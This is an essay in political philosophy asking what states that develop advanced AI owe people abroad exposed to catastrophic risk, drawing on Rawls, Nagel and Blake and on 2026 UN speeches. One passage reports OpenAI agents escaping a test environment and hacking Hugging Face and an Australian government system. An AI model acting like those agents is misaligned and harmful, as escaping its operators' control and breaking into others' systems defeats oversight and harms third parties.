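# What is owed to people abroad when one country decides to run AI risks

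## A risk to everyone, decided in a few countries

The most advanced AI systems come from a few companies in the United States and China, and the heads of some of those companies say the technology could endanger people everywhere. On 23 September 2026, Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, told the UN Security Council that AI, if managed poorly, could be "a risk to humanity as a whole". Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, told the same meeting that "we could lose control of the future to AI". ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026) reports both warnings.

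Very few of the people in that danger can vote on it. United States citizens make up about 4 percent of the world's population. When the US government decides alone whether to permit, slow or stop a line of AI development, the other 96 percent are outsiders, people who bear the risk but are not citizens of the deciding country. Americans are outsiders when the Chinese government makes such a decision. Political philosophers disagree about what the deciding government owes outsiders, and international law answers the question only in part.

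The danger is an AI catastrophe, meaning that AI causes mass death or a permanent loss of human control over the future. A developer state is one that could regulate or stop the companies building the most advanced AI in its territory.

### Who decides

France called the UN Security Council's September session, its first on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, according to *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026). Altman said at the session that labs in San Francisco could not make the most important decisions alone, and that democratic processes and governments "accountable to the people they serve" had to shape them (*AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*, BNN Bloomberg, 2026).

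That leaves open which government. The US government has power over OpenAI but does not answer to a woman in Monrovia, and her own government, which is supposed to answer to her, has no such power. Altman did add that the international level would require cooperation. ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026) also quotes him describing a bad future in which people feel that AI is "something being done to them", which already fairly describes the position of the woman in Monrovia.

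AI development is concentrated in the United States and China. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), a group of 40 experts that the UN General Assembly set up, put the American share of computing power in the world's top 500 AI supercomputers at 75 percent and the Chinese share at 15 percent. Companies in those two countries also develop almost all the leading general-purpose models. *Geopolitics of AI*, by the research group Epoch AI, uses customs records to estimate that 72 percent of AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China.

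Ownership is more concentrated still. Epoch AI calculated that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is among the five, so a US government that wanted to slow development could act on the companies that own the computers as well as those that build the models.

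Other states have much less leverage. A few have some because they control critical inputs to the supply of AI chips. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI found that most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise even to assess the most capable models and depend on systems they cannot build, inspect or audit.

### How the harm would travel, and how likely it is

Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI scientist and co-chair of the UN panel, warned the Council of three threats: catastrophic misuse, concentration of power and loss of control. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports these and Amodei's warning that someone could use AI to develop biological weapons. A pathogen spreads with travellers regardless of where the model that helped to design it was trained, and the person who misuses the model may live in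 a third country. A state or company with far stronger AI than anyone else could also impose its will on other countries.

Loss of control would spread over networks. An AI agent is a program that plans and acts towards a goal with little supervision, and one that escapes its operators can reach computers in any country. This has already happened on a small scale. Stanciuc reports that in July 2026 OpenAI agents got out of their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, which counted about 17,600 actions by the agents over five days. Australia said that an OpenAI agent had hacked a government system and that word of it came only months later, according to a headline beside The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026). These incidents killed nobody and were far from catastrophic, but the Australian one crossed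 a border without anyone having decided that it should.

The size of the risk is disputed. *UN chief urges global AI co-operation* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports that President Trump called the threat that AI might destroy humanity "a hoax", while António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, warned that a race to the bottom on safety could end in "a gigantic disaster at global level". Bengio's claim is more guarded than some of the headlines. *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of ‘catastrophic harm’* (Kawamori, 2026) quotes him as saying that science cannot currently guarantee that AI will not cause catastrophic harm, which is compatible with a low probability of such harm.

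Even a low probability would need to be justified, because so many people are exposed. If, for illustration, a policy added a one-in-a-thousand chance that AI kills everyone, the expected loss would be about eight million lives. There is no agreed estimate of the actual probability. Philosophers use the term "risk imposition" for raising the chance that someone else is harmed, whether or not the harm follows.

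Imposing a risk is also a choice, so the people who impose it can owe others a justification, as nobody does for an earthquake. Bengio told the Council that the AI race was the product of the companies' own choices, rejecting their frequent claim that none of them can leave it. Altman agreed with him on this point. He denied that a race locks OpenAI in and said that the company had slowed down before and would do so again, though ABC News noted that OpenAI and Anthropic had both released new models in the week after their first calls for a slower pace. A government that lets the companies proceed is also making a choice, and the American delegation, which rejected international controls at the same session, did not deny this.

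### Public reason inside one country

The American philosopher John Rawls gave the best-known account of when people must justify their use of political power to others, and he wrote it for the citizens of a single country. *Political Liberalism* (1993) starts from the fact that people who can think and speak freely go on disagreeing about religion, morality and the purpose of life, many of them in good faith. Yet they live under one set of laws, which the state enforces on all of them, so a Catholic, a Muslim and an atheist can each ask what right the others have to make her obey.

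Rawls replied with the liberal principle of legitimacy. Citizens use political power properly when they act under a constitution whose essentials all of them, as free and equal persons, could reasonably be expected to endorse. His later essay *The Idea of Public Reason Revisited* (1997) sets out a criterion of reciprocity for anyone who proposes a law. She must sincerely believe that her reasons are sufficient, and reasonably think that other citizens could accept them as free and equal, rather than because they are manipulated, dominated or too weak to refuse. Public reason therefore requires people who hold political power to justify it by reasons that all reasonable people subject to it could accept.

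A legislator who defends a Sunday closing law by saying that God commanded a day of rest gives an atheist no reason she could accept without changing her religious views. If the legislator argues instead that shop workers need a day off with their families, the atheist may still vote against the law, but she has heard a reason she could accept. Public reason does not require her actual consent, but it does limit the evidence the legislator may use, since Rawls allowed appeals to science only where its methods and conclusions are not controversial. The probability of an AI catastrophe is very controversial, so the standard would be hard to apply to AI even if everyone at risk lived in one country.

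Several parts of Rawls's account depend on people sharing a country, and people abroad do not share one with those who decide to run the risk. Rawls treated a society as closed, with members who enter by birth and leave by death. They cannot easily leave its laws behind, which is one reason they can demand a justification for them. In a democracy, as he saw it, political power is the power of the citizens as a body, so each citizen both obeys the law and shares in making it. The reasons citizens give each other come from ideas in their common political culture, above all the idea that they are free and equal.

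Hardly any of this holds between an American regulator and a farmer in Kenya. American law does not tax the farmer or imprison him, he has no share in making it, and he and the regulator may have no political tradition in common. But the regulator's decision could kill him. The farmer has no claim to reasons if that claim depends on being commanded by a state, but his claim is as good as any American's if it depends on someone else having power over whether he lives.

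The state that commands citizens is usually also the one that can endanger them, so Rawls's account of public reason among citizens did not need to separate command and danger as grounds for owing people a justification. It therefore does not settle what a state owes people abroad whom it endangers but does not command. Rawls addressed relations between societies in a separate theory, the Law of Peoples.

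### Four things a government might owe

People who say that outsiders "deserve an answer" can mean several things, and a simple case helps to separate them. Suppose a government builds a dam a few kilometres upstream of its border to supply its own cities with cheap power. A town in the next country lies below the dam, and each year there is a small chance that the dam will fail and drown the town. Even if the dam stands for a century without a crack, the government will have imposed a risk on the town.

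An **explanation** consists of the facts and the government's actual reasons, including what it is building, how the dam could fail, and why it chose that site. Sometimes a government owes only this. When the operators open the gates for maintenance and the river rises by a harmless half metre, people in the town need a warning so that they can move their boats, but the operators don't owe them a defence of the maintenance schedule. An explanation can also be complete and honest without justifying anything. For example, a government might admit that it chose the site because the people the dam would drown are foreigners.

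A **justification** is a reason that the townspeople could accept while regarding themselves as the equals of the people upstream. For example, the dam might hold back spring floods that used to kill people in both countries, and the engineers might have built it to the standard they use above their own cities. The government can owe the town such a reason without owing it a vote, or every detail of the dam's design, which might help a saboteur. Officials don't have to consult the townspeople to work out whether they *could* accept a reason. This makes the duty easy to fulfill but also easy to abuse, because the officials are judging their own case.

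A **say** is a role in the decision procedure, ranging from a right to be consulted to a veto. Suppose a treaty gives the town's country a third of the votes on a joint river commission, and its delegates vote against the dam and lose. The upstream government has given them the say the treaty promised, even if nobody ever offered them a reason they could accept.

A **remedy** is what the government owes after harm, such as rescue, compensation or rebuilding. Suppose the dam fails in an earthquake stronger than any on record. The government had good reasons for building it and had told the town everything, and the town's delegates had voted in favour. The government may still owe the townspeople compensation for their houses.

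AI risk differs from the dam in two ways. First, a dam failure leaves survivors, courts and a government with money, but an AI catastrophe might leave none of these. A developer state therefore cannot promise to remedy the worst harm afterwards, and must provide whatever it owes for that harm beforehand. A remedy is still possible for smaller harms, such as a break-in at a foreign ministry. Second, the town can hire an engineer to check the dam for cracks, whereas most states cannot inspect the AI systems that put them at risk and would have to take the explanation they are given on trust.

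### Four answers

Statists hold that the full demands of justice and justification apply only among people who share a state, so a government answers to its own people for its AI policy. Rawls held that peoples owe one another reasons for the policies that affect them. By "peoples" he meant politically organised societies with their own governments and a moral character. Cosmopolitans take individual persons everywhere as the basic units of moral concern, so they hold that a government owes reasons to each person it puts at risk. Defenders of the all-affected principle think that everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it, and not just be given reasons for it.

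## The view that a government answers only to its own people

In 2025 and 2026 the United States government defended this view at the United Nations, in front of governments whose people would bear the risk. Philosophers had developed a more careful version two decades earlier, in a dispute about world poverty.

### The American position

Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, told the Security Council in September 2025 that the United States rejected "centralized control and global governance of AI" by international bodies (Arms Control Association, *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*). He also dismissed existential risk, the risk that AI destroys humanity or its future, as an "ideological fixation" (CSIS, *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*). He rejected global governance again at a summit in New Delhi the following February, saying that rules for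 AI should fit the needs of "particular people" and so "must be local" (New India Abroad, *US rejects global AI governance pushes sovereign stack at Delhi summit*, 2026).

Differences in local needs are a good reason to decide much of AI policy nationally. Kenyan teachers and parents know better than a commission in Geneva how a chatbot should behave in a Kenyan classroom. But people everywhere share an interest in not dying in a pandemic, so the same reasoning does not show that catastrophic risks must be governed locally.

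Trump spoke about AI at the UN General Assembly on 22 September 2026. He said that the United States "totally rejects" any "globalist scheme" to control AI, which he now calls superintelligence, and he compared people who warn of an AI catastrophe to people who had warned about global warming (Borenstein, 2026, *Is it 'killer robots' or 'super intelligence'?*). He also said he would not "stifle growth of something that will be bigger than the industrial revolution" (Roytburg, 2026, *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'*). *Trump criticises UN, multilateralism, declares 'there's no global govt'* (IANS, 2026) quotes him on the UN: "There is no global government."

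The next day, Kratsios told the Security Council that worries about controlling AI were "not a reason to pause its further development" or to constrain it with new global structures, as quoted in Borenstein and Peltz's *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council* (2026). According to Anadolu Ajansı's Turkish report of the speech, *ABD'li yetkili, "süper yapay zekaya" yönelik küresel kontrol mekanizmasına karşı olduklarını belirtti*, he added that the representatives of the American people would make laws and regulations for the American people, and that the other governments should do the same for theirs.

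These speeches mix two different claims. Trump mostly denied that the danger exists, and if he is right, a government has little to justify to anyone. Kratsios's remark about whom representatives legislate for would apply even if the danger were as large as Altman and Amodei fear. It therefore answers the question of what a government owes outsiders, and it deserves a better defence than a speech can give.

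American practice has been less absolute than the speeches. Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026) reports that Jacob Helberg, an under secretary of state, said the government was still talking to allies about coordinating responses to some national security threats. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Washington and Beijing had discussed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security, according to Borenstein and Peltz. Telling a rival government about an accident is a form of explanation, even if done out of self-interest.

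Few other governments shared the American view, though that doesn't make it wrong. Before the General Assembly met, more than 20 countries, most of them European, called for binding safety measures. Roytburg notes that China, like the United States, withheld its support. Gold (2026), in *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety*, nonetheless contrasts Trump's wish to leave AI "exactly where it is" with the position of Xi Jinping, the Chinese president.

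### The practical case

Voters can hold decision-makers accountable more easily when one government holds the power. A voter in Ohio who thinks her government is too lax about AI knows whom to vote against. If an international commission decided instead, she could not remove its members, and her own government could blame them for the result. Trump has called global governance a form of "coercion and dominance", according to Nonzero's *Trump's Dangerous AI Nationalism*. The phrase reflects a serious worry that a world regulator would give orders to Americans who had not chosen it and could not dismiss it.

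There is also no world electorate to which such a regulator could answer, since there are no world parties or world elections. In the UN, governments vote, including some that nobody elected. Moving the decision from the US government to the UN would therefore give a vote to the government of Liberia, but not to the woman in Monrovia.

Another difficulty is that if a country needed other states' permission to build an AI system, a rival could refuse and then build the same system in secret. This danger depends on whether the international body deciding the matter needs every member's agreement to allow development or to forbid it, since any member can then block that decision. In the UN Security Council, any permanent member can veto a ban. The United States is a permanent member, so the Council could not impose a binding limit on American AI over its veto.

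These three arguments count against giving outsiders a say in a government's decision, but they give much less support to the claim that the government may refuse to explain its decision to them. The American government could make the decision alone, answer only to American voters in elections, and still publish its reasons for thinking the risk to Liberians is acceptable. It would have to withhold some details that might help a rival or a terrorist, but it already does that when it explains itself to Americans.

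A statist can also argue that outsiders don't need reasons because American self-interest already protects them. An AI catastrophe would kill Americans too. The benefits of AI also cross borders, and Kratsios told the Council that he wanted allies and partners to share in them. On this view, a government that took good care of its own citizens would therefore take good care of foreigners too, even if it never considered them.

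How well this works depends on who gets the benefits. Suppose a policy brings the world benefits worth B and adds a probability p of a catastrophe that would cost the world L. A government that counted everyone equally would go ahead if

B > p × L.

A government that counts only its own citizens looks at their share of the benefits, s, and their share of the loss, c. It goes ahead if

s × B > c × p × L.

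The highest risk it will accept is therefore s/c times the highest risk that the impartial government will accept. Americans would suffer about 4 percent of the loss if everyone died. If they also received 4 percent of the benefits, the two governments would accept the same maximum risk, and American self-interest would protect Liberians as well as impartiality would. If Americans received 40 percent of the benefits, their government would accept a risk ten times as high as the impartial government would.

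Nobody knows the real share, and lives and profits are hard to measure in the same unit. But five American companies own most of the world's AI computing power, so 4 percent looks too low. Self-interest gives outsiders some protection, but probably less than they would choose for themselves.

### Nagel and Blake

The practical case leaves open whether outsiders have any claim to reasons in the first place. The best-known argument that they lack the claims citizens have comes from the American philosopher Thomas Nagel, in *The Problem of Global Justice* (2005). Nagel took from Thomas Hobbes, the seventeenth-century English philosopher, the thought that justice needs a sovereign, because people cannot rely on one another to follow fair rules unless someone enforces them. He then added a claim about what a sovereign does to its subjects. His argument runs roughly as follows:

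1. People owe one another justice, over and above basic decency, only if they live under institutions that coerce them and also act in their name.
2. Only sovereign states have institutions of this kind.
3. No sovereign state rules the whole world.
4. Therefore people owe justice to their fellow citizens, and do not owe it to everyone.

The argument depends mostly on its first premise. A state that taxes a citizen claims to act for her, so it also asks her to regard the tax law as partly her own. She can reply that a law made in her name should not leave her worse off than others for no good reason. A foreigner can't make that reply, because nobody has asked him to accept the law or to see himself as its author. Nagel accepted this conclusion even for immigration laws, which states do enforce against foreigners.

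Michael Blake, in *Distributive Justice, State Coercion, and Autonomy* (2001), relied on coercion alone:

1. Everyone has a claim to live autonomously, which means choosing and pursuing their own plans from a decent range of options.
2. Coercion puts someone else's will in place of the person's own, so anyone who coerces her needs a justification that she could accept.
3. A state coerces its citizens all the time, through courts, police and taxes, and its laws on property and contract largely settle who ends up with what.
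4. The state must therefore justify the resulting shares to each citizen, including the poorest.
5. A state does not coerce foreigners in this way, so it need not justify to them why its citizens have more than they do.

Either argument can be used to defend the American position. An American law that lets a company train a more dangerous model is not made in the name of a Kenyan farmer, so he has no complaint of the kind Nagel described. The law does not coerce him either. A mugger who demands your money or your life replaces your will with his own. A firm that stores explosives next to your house may put you in more danger than the mugger does, but it leaves you free to do as you like until they explode. Exposing people to AI risk is much more like storing the explosives, so Blake's special demand for justification does not apply.

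### Duties to share and duties not to harm

Nagel and Blake were both asking whether a rich country must justify being richer than a poor one, so their arguments concern duties to share. A duty not to harm has a different basis, and neither philosopher thought it applied only within a country's borders.

On Nagel's view, a government that builds a dam upstream of a foreign town doesn't have to sell the town power at the price its own cities pay, or make the townspeople as rich as its citizens, but it may not drown them. Nagel held that some moral duties exist before any state does and protect every human being, among them the duties that correspond to basic rights against violence and enslavement. He included a duty to relieve people of extreme threats when this requires no serious sacrifice. These duties come from seeing another person's life as mattering in the way one's own does, so they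 don't depend on shared citizenship.

Blake's argument gives even less support to the view that a government owes people abroad no justification. His first premise is that everyone has a claim to the conditions of an autonomous life, and he thought liberals should object whenever people anywhere lack them. He also allowed that there are kinds of coercion besides a state's coercion of its citizens, and that each needs its own kind of justification. An AI catastrophe that killed the Kenyan farmer would take away every option he had. If Blake's special demand does not arise in the farmer's case, then he cannot demand an equal share of American wealth, but it does not follow that nobody has to justify anything to him.

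A duty not to harm people abroad cannot be a duty never to impose a risk on them, or no airline could fly over a foreign city. Some risks to outsiders must be permissible. Whether a particular risk is permissible depends on how likely and how bad the harm would be, what precautions the government takes, and whether it could get the same benefits more safely. A government that claims to be within its rights is claiming that its policy passes a test of this sort. It therefore needs reasons that take account of foreign lives, even if it never discloses those reasons.

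The statist can fairly reply that the American government might owe Liberians care about AI without owing them an explanation of its decisions. A driver, similarly, owes pedestrians care but doesn't have to tell them why she took that road. On this view, if the government has weighed Liberians' lives properly, it has done its duty to them and needs to explain itself only to its own voters.

The driver, though, has passed a test and faces speed limits, police and courts. The pedestrian doesn't need her explanation because other people check on her for him. Outsiders have few such checks on a developer state, since the law on cross-border harm is hard to enforce against a powerful one. Roytburg reports that Trump named a "high IQ" president as the only safeguard AI needed, and outsiders have no part in choosing the president. People in Monrovia can't tell a government that takes great care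 from one that merely claims to. The duty to give reasons is strong here because other protections are weak, and it would weaken if someone else could inspect American AI on outsiders' behalf.

A statist might object that the American government isn't harming anyone, since private companies build the systems and the government only lets them. Nagel's duty to relieve people of extreme threats would then apply instead of the duty not to harm, but that duty lapses when fulfilling it requires a serious sacrifice. Giving up much of the growth that Trump expects from AI might well count as one.

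But the American government can't easily present itself as a bystander who happens to see someone in danger. Roytburg reports that it stalled the release of Mythos, an Anthropic model, and that Trump has boasted of the administration's "CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" over AI companies. Since the government can stop a release, it makes a choice when it allows one. CSIS describes how it also promotes the technology abroad, under an executive order of July 2025 that aims at worldwide adoption of American AI. None of this proves that permitting a risk is as bad as creating it, a point on which moral philosophers disagree.

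Joshua Cohen and Charles Sabel made a more general objection in *Extra Rempublicam Nulla Justitia?* (2006). They argued that Nagel recognised only basic humanitarian duties to everyone and full justice among citizens, with nothing in between. Bodies that make important rules across borders can owe the people affected some consideration of their interests and some account of the decisions, without owing them equal shares. Cohen and Sabel had in mind bodies such as the World Trade Organization, which differ from a single state acting alone. But a duty to give outsiders reasons for running AI risks would still fit well between Nagel's two categories, because it requires a good deal more than charity but much less than equality.

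### When one country's choice undoes another's

Kratsios applied the same rule to the United States and every other government, that each should make laws for its own people. A rule that everyone may use has a better claim to be fair than one that favours its author. In New Delhi he described sovereignty in similar terms, as using the best technology "for the benefit of your people" and charting a national destiny, according to the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026).

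The rule works when one country's choice doesn't affect another. Kenya can keep AI out of its courtrooms while the United States allows it, and each gets the policy it chose. Now suppose the Kenyan parliament, legislating for Kenyans as Kratsios recommends, bans within Kenya any AI system that could escape human control. An American company lawfully builds one, and it escapes. Kenyans then face the danger their parliament voted to spare them, even though their government followed the rule.

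In this example, both countries had the same authority, but only one had any control over the outcome. When a danger spreads like this, the most permissive country that can build the system sets the level of risk for all the others. A cautious country can make the world safer only if every other capable country is cautious too. Bengio told the Council in September 2026 that this was a danger "none can contain alone", according to The News International.

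This also weakens the foundation that Nagel took from Hobbes. In *Leviathan* (1651), Hobbes observed that kings live without a common ruler and point their weapons at one another. He thought this far less miserable than the same condition among individuals, because each king still protects the work and lives of his subjects. People can reasonably look only to their own state as long as it can protect them. The government of Liberia cannot protect its citizens from a system running in a data centre in Texas, so telling them to complain to their own government gives them very little.

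American officials do not always accept the rule when it works against them. In early September 2026, three weeks before his speech to the Council, Kratsios was pressing the G20, a group of large economies, for lighter AI regulation. According to TechRadar's *US and AI bosses ask G20 not to regulate AI*, the reason was possible damage to American profits. A state may try to persuade another without denying its sovereignty. But if a foreign legislature should consider the loss of American profits before it regulates AI, Congress should also consider the loss of foreign lives before it decides not to.

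The statist's best answer is that almost every policy of a large country affects people abroad. When the US central bank raises interest rates, governments in Latin America can find it harder to pay their debts, and some of their citizens lose their jobs. If causing such effects created a duty to justify the policy to foreigners, the United States would have to justify each rate increase to people around the world. States deal with these effects by making agreements when it suits them, and they can do the same with AI.

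Drawing a line at grave harm can partly meet this answer. A foreign government can protect itself against higher interest rates by borrowing less or holding larger reserves, and its citizens can recover from a recession. A country has no comparable defence against a catastrophe that kills its people, and they can't recover from it. A duty to give reasons for policies that risk killing foreigners on a large scale would not apply to the central bank.

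The appeal to agreements is more troubling, because what a state gets from a bargain depends roughly on what it can offer. China's AI industry worries Washington, so the two governments discuss notifying each other of incidents. Britain will lead the G20 in 2027, and Foreign Secretary Ed Miliband told the Council that Britain would use the position to seek a single set of global safety standards, according to Borenstein and Peltz. Liberia has no frontier AI to restrain and no seat of its own at the G20. If outsiders are owed only what their governments can bargain for, Liberians may get nothing, even though a catastrophe would kill them as surely as it would kill people in China.

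## Rawls's view that peoples owe reasons to other peoples

A country with little to offer does badly in any bargain. In *The Law of Peoples*, Rawls (1999) looked for terms between countries that would not depend on their strength. He asked what foreign policy a just liberal society should follow, and answered with principles that other societies, including some that are not liberal democracies, could accept as equals. A government that follows these principles also explains its policies to the other peoples they involve.

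If Rawls's argument covers AI, the American government owes Liberia reasons for its AI policy even though Liberia has nothing to offer in return. It owes those reasons to the Liberians as a people, rather than to each Liberian separately.

### Peoples and states

Rawls wrote about "peoples" rather than "states" because he rejected the traditional idea of a state. A state in this sense seeks power, wealth and prestige, and it deals fairly with others when that serves its interests. For three centuries, lawyers and diplomats had held that states could go to war to advance their interests and could treat the population inside their borders as they liked. Rawls denied that any government has these two powers.

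Rawls described a liberal people as having a reasonably just democratic government that its voters control. Its citizens share what John Stuart Mill called "common sympathies", a feeling of belonging together that makes them want to live under one government. It also has a moral character, in that it offers other peoples fair terms and keeps to them even when it could gain by cheating, as long as it can count on them to do the same. A people has its own interests, such as its territory, the safety of its citizens, its free institutions and its self-respect, but it pursues them only in ways that other peoples could accept.

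Suppose a government learns that a new AI system would make its citizens richer but carry a small risk of disaster abroad. A traditional state would ask whether the countries at risk could retaliate, while what Rawls calls a people would also ask whether those countries could reasonably accept the risk.

Real governments often fall short of this standard. Rawls required that a people's government not serve large concentrations of corporate power that are hidden from the public and almost unaccountable. He complained that when American politicians depend on rich donors, laws "are bought and sold". If AI companies wrote a country's AI laws, that country would, to that extent, no longer be acting as a people.

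Rawls's account also covers "decent" peoples, which are not liberal democracies. A decent people doesn't try to conquer others, honours basic human rights, and consults its members through the groups they belong to. Its officials must answer dissenters and may not dismiss them as incompetent. His example was an imaginary Muslim country called Kazanistan, where only Muslims can hold the highest offices but people of other religions worship without fear. He thought liberal peoples should treat Kazanistan as an equal, because contempt would cause resentment there and a decent people is more likely to reform itself if others respect it.

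Liberal and decent peoples together form what he called the Society of Peoples. Other countries fall outside it:

- **Outlaw states** go to war for gain or violate human rights.
- **Burdened societies** are in historical, social or economic circumstances that make a just or decent government very hard to achieve.
- **Benevolent absolutisms** honour human rights but give their members no real part in political decisions.

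Rawls did not sort today's countries into these groups. He admitted that if we set the standard very high, no actual country is a liberal or a decent people. The principles are therefore an ideal that real governments can approach. They guide American or Chinese conduct only as far as those governments try to act as peoples.

### The second original position

Rawls had earlier asked what principles people would choose for their own society if they did not know their place in it. He called this imagined situation the original position, and the lack of knowledge the veil of ignorance. Someone who doesn't know whether she is rich or poor can't rig the rules in her own favour.

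In *The Law of Peoples* Rawls used the original position again, with representatives of peoples in place of individual citizens. The representatives do not know the size of their people's territory or population, how strong it is compared with others, what natural resources it has, or how developed its economy is. They do know that conditions in their country are good enough for a constitutional democracy. Each tries to do the best for her own people, but since she might represent a weak one, she has no reason to press for terms that favour the strong. For example, representatives who don't know whether their economy is large or small would agree to rules that keep trade fair.

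He argued that they would accept eight principles, which he took largely from the tradition of international law. In shortened form:

1. Peoples are free and independent, and other peoples respect this.
2. Peoples keep their treaties.
3. Peoples are equal, and they are parties to the agreements that bind them.
4. Peoples do not intervene in one another's affairs.
5. Peoples may defend themselves, but may not start wars for other reasons.
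6. Peoples honour human rights.
7. Peoples observe limits on how they fight.
8. Peoples help societies whose circumstances keep them from having a just or decent government.

Representatives of decent peoples, choosing in their own original position, would accept the same eight principles. Rawls thought the representatives would see no reason to depart from equality between peoples, and would spend their time on what the principles mean in practice rather than on choosing them from a long list.

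Rawls argued that peoples would not accept utilitarianism, the view that the right policy is the one with the greatest total benefit, whoever receives it. In his view, no people would agree as a first principle that benefits to another people can outweigh hardships imposed on itself.

### What officials have to explain

Global public reason is the set of shared reasons that peoples use to justify to one another the policies that affect them. Rawls took its content from the Law of Peoples. An official may therefore appeal to independence, treaties, self-defence or human rights, but may not rest her case on a religion or philosophy that other peoples could reasonably reject. When she proposes a principle for relations between peoples, she must think it reasonable for the others to accept it.

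According to Rawls, presidents, legislators, other officials and candidates for office have a moral duty to explain to other peoples their reasons for foreign policy and for "affairs of state that involve other societies". No court enforces this duty. Decent peoples have it too, but Rawls did not extend it to companies. Ordinary citizens should ask what foreign policy they would think most reasonable if they were in office, and turn against politicians who ignore public reason. On this view, an American voter owes something to Liberians when she votes, although Liberians cannot vote against the politicians she elects.

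Rawls's phrase about policy that "involves" other societies makes more sense if it covers any policy that puts another people in grave danger, including AI policy, even though AI policy is mostly domestic law. A dam is also a domestic project, but it involves the town below it if its failure could drown people there. Rawls did not discuss such a case. But if his phrase covered only diplomacy and war, a government could escape the duty by endangering foreigners through its energy ministry instead of its army.

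The American speeches of September 2026 do fairly well by this standard in one respect. When Kratsios told the Security Council that each country's representatives should make laws for their own people, he gave a reason in the right form, since the independence of peoples comes first on Rawls's list and any government can appeal to it. But reciprocity also requires Kratsios to believe that Liberia could reasonably accept his rule as an equal, and not just because it is too weak to object. Liberia has good grounds to refuse, because the Kenyan ban in the example could not keep out the danger from an American system.

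Trump's remark that he would not stifle growth is further from public reason, because growth in one country does not give another a reason to accept a danger. Kratsios came closer when he said he wanted allies and partners to share the benefits, but this gives no reason to countries that are neither. When Trump calls the danger a hoax, other peoples can fairly ask for the evidence.

It is less clear what officials owe to people outside the Society of Peoples. A country in a civil war may have no decent government, in which case nobody represents it in the second original position. Yet an AI catastrophe would kill its people too. Rawls's discussion of war suggests he would have thought they were owed something. He wrote that a well-ordered people should show even its enemies, through its actions and public statements, the kind of peace it seeks. He also held that in 1945 the United States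 owed the Japanese people an offer of negotiations before it took steps as drastic as fire-bombing their cities and attacking Hiroshima and Nagasaki. If a government owes that much to a people it is fighting, it surely owes something to a people that merely lacks a decent government.

### AI behind the veil

Suppose the representatives are considering a rule that lets each state run catastrophic risks on its own judgment. They know that some countries will become developer states and most will not, but none knows which kind she represents.

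A representative whose people turns out to be a developer state would gain from this rule, because her government could build what it liked without justifying it to anyone abroad. If her people is not a developer state, it could lose everything Rawls counted among a people's fundamental interests, including its territory, its institutions and the lives of its citizens, in a catastrophe caused by a decision it had no part in and perhaps never heard about. That loss would be far greater than the developer state's gain, because a developer state that has to give reasons still keeps all of these things.

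The rule isn't even clearly good for developer states. It gives every other developer the same freedom, so a representative who turned out to represent the United States would have allowed China to endanger Americans on its own judgment. She might still prefer the rule if she expected her country to stay far ahead, but behind the veil she would have no basis for expecting that.

The representatives would also have reasons to avoid the opposite extremes. If they banned every activity with any chance of catastrophe, they would lose vaccines that could come from research on dangerous viruses and cures that could come from AI systems. If they required every people's consent, one government could hold up all the others, which would limit the independence the representatives care about. They would probably settle on a compromise under which a people may impose a catastrophic risk only for reasons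 it could reasonably expect each of the others to accept, and must tell them those reasons.

Rawls's reason for rejecting utilitarianism helps show how demanding this rule would be. Suppose a line of AI development would bring the world 100 units of benefit and 50 of expected loss, so the impartial government described earlier would go ahead. The developer's people make up 4 percent of the world's population, so they bear 2 units of the expected loss, but they receive 60 units of the benefit.

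| | Benefits | Expected loss | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's people | 60 | 2 | +58 |
| All other peoples | 40 | 48 | −8 |
| The world | 100 | 50 | +50 |

A utilitarian would approve, because the world gains 50 units. The other peoples can object that they are made worse off so that the developer's people can gain, and Rawls said no people would accept that as a first principle. The developer could try to meet the objection by passing on more than 8 units of its benefits, but it would have to make sure that each people gained overall, since a large gain for Germany would not make up for a loss to Liberia.

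Adding and subtracting units in this way also gives growth more weight than the representatives would. Rawls counted the well-being of citizens among a people's interests, but he saw no good reason for a society to ask for more wealth than it needs to sustain just institutions. A rich people that already has such institutions would gain comfort from faster growth but could cease to exist in a catastrophe. Benefits to burdened societies would count for more, because growth might make decent government possible there. A representative who thought her people might be poor could therefore accept more risk than one who was sure hers was rich.

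Two governments could both accept the rule and still disagree about whether a particular AI system meets it, because the device does not give the probability of a catastrophe. But they would at least be disagreeing about a danger to both of them, and the one running the risk could not end the argument by saying the decision was its own business.

### What the eight principles leave out

None of the eight principles covers risks that one people imposes on another without meaning harm. The duty of non-intervention doesn't apply, because training an AI model in Texas is not an intervention in Kenya's affairs. The duty to keep treaties binds only the countries that signed them. The duty to help burdened societies cannot be fulfilled after a catastrophe that leaves nobody to help.

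Respect for independence comes closer, because a people that no longer exists is not independent. But Rawls explained the limits of independence with cases such as secession and the oppression of minorities, where one group wants to control another.

Human rights are the most promising place to look in Rawls's view for a duty to people abroad. His list includes a right to life, which he took to cover security and the means of subsistence. He used human rights mainly to limit what a government may do to people in its own territory, and to say when others may intervene. But he also required soldiers to respect the human rights of enemy civilians in war, so he accepted that a government can violate the rights of people abroad. He did not go on to say that a government can also violate them in peacetime by exposing people abroad to a serious and unjustified danger, though that would be a short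 step.

Human rights would also suit global public reason, because societies that agree on little else can accept them on different grounds. Some people accept them because they think human life is sacred, others because they see rights as part of a contract between citizens and the state, and others because rights have reduced suffering. Scholars have found support for them in African, Islamic, Confucian and Western traditions. Rawls refused to rest them on any doctrine about God or human nature, since a decent people might reject it. If Liberia's government says that an American policy endangers its citizens' lives, an official in Washington doesn't need to share its religion or politics to see why that is an objection.

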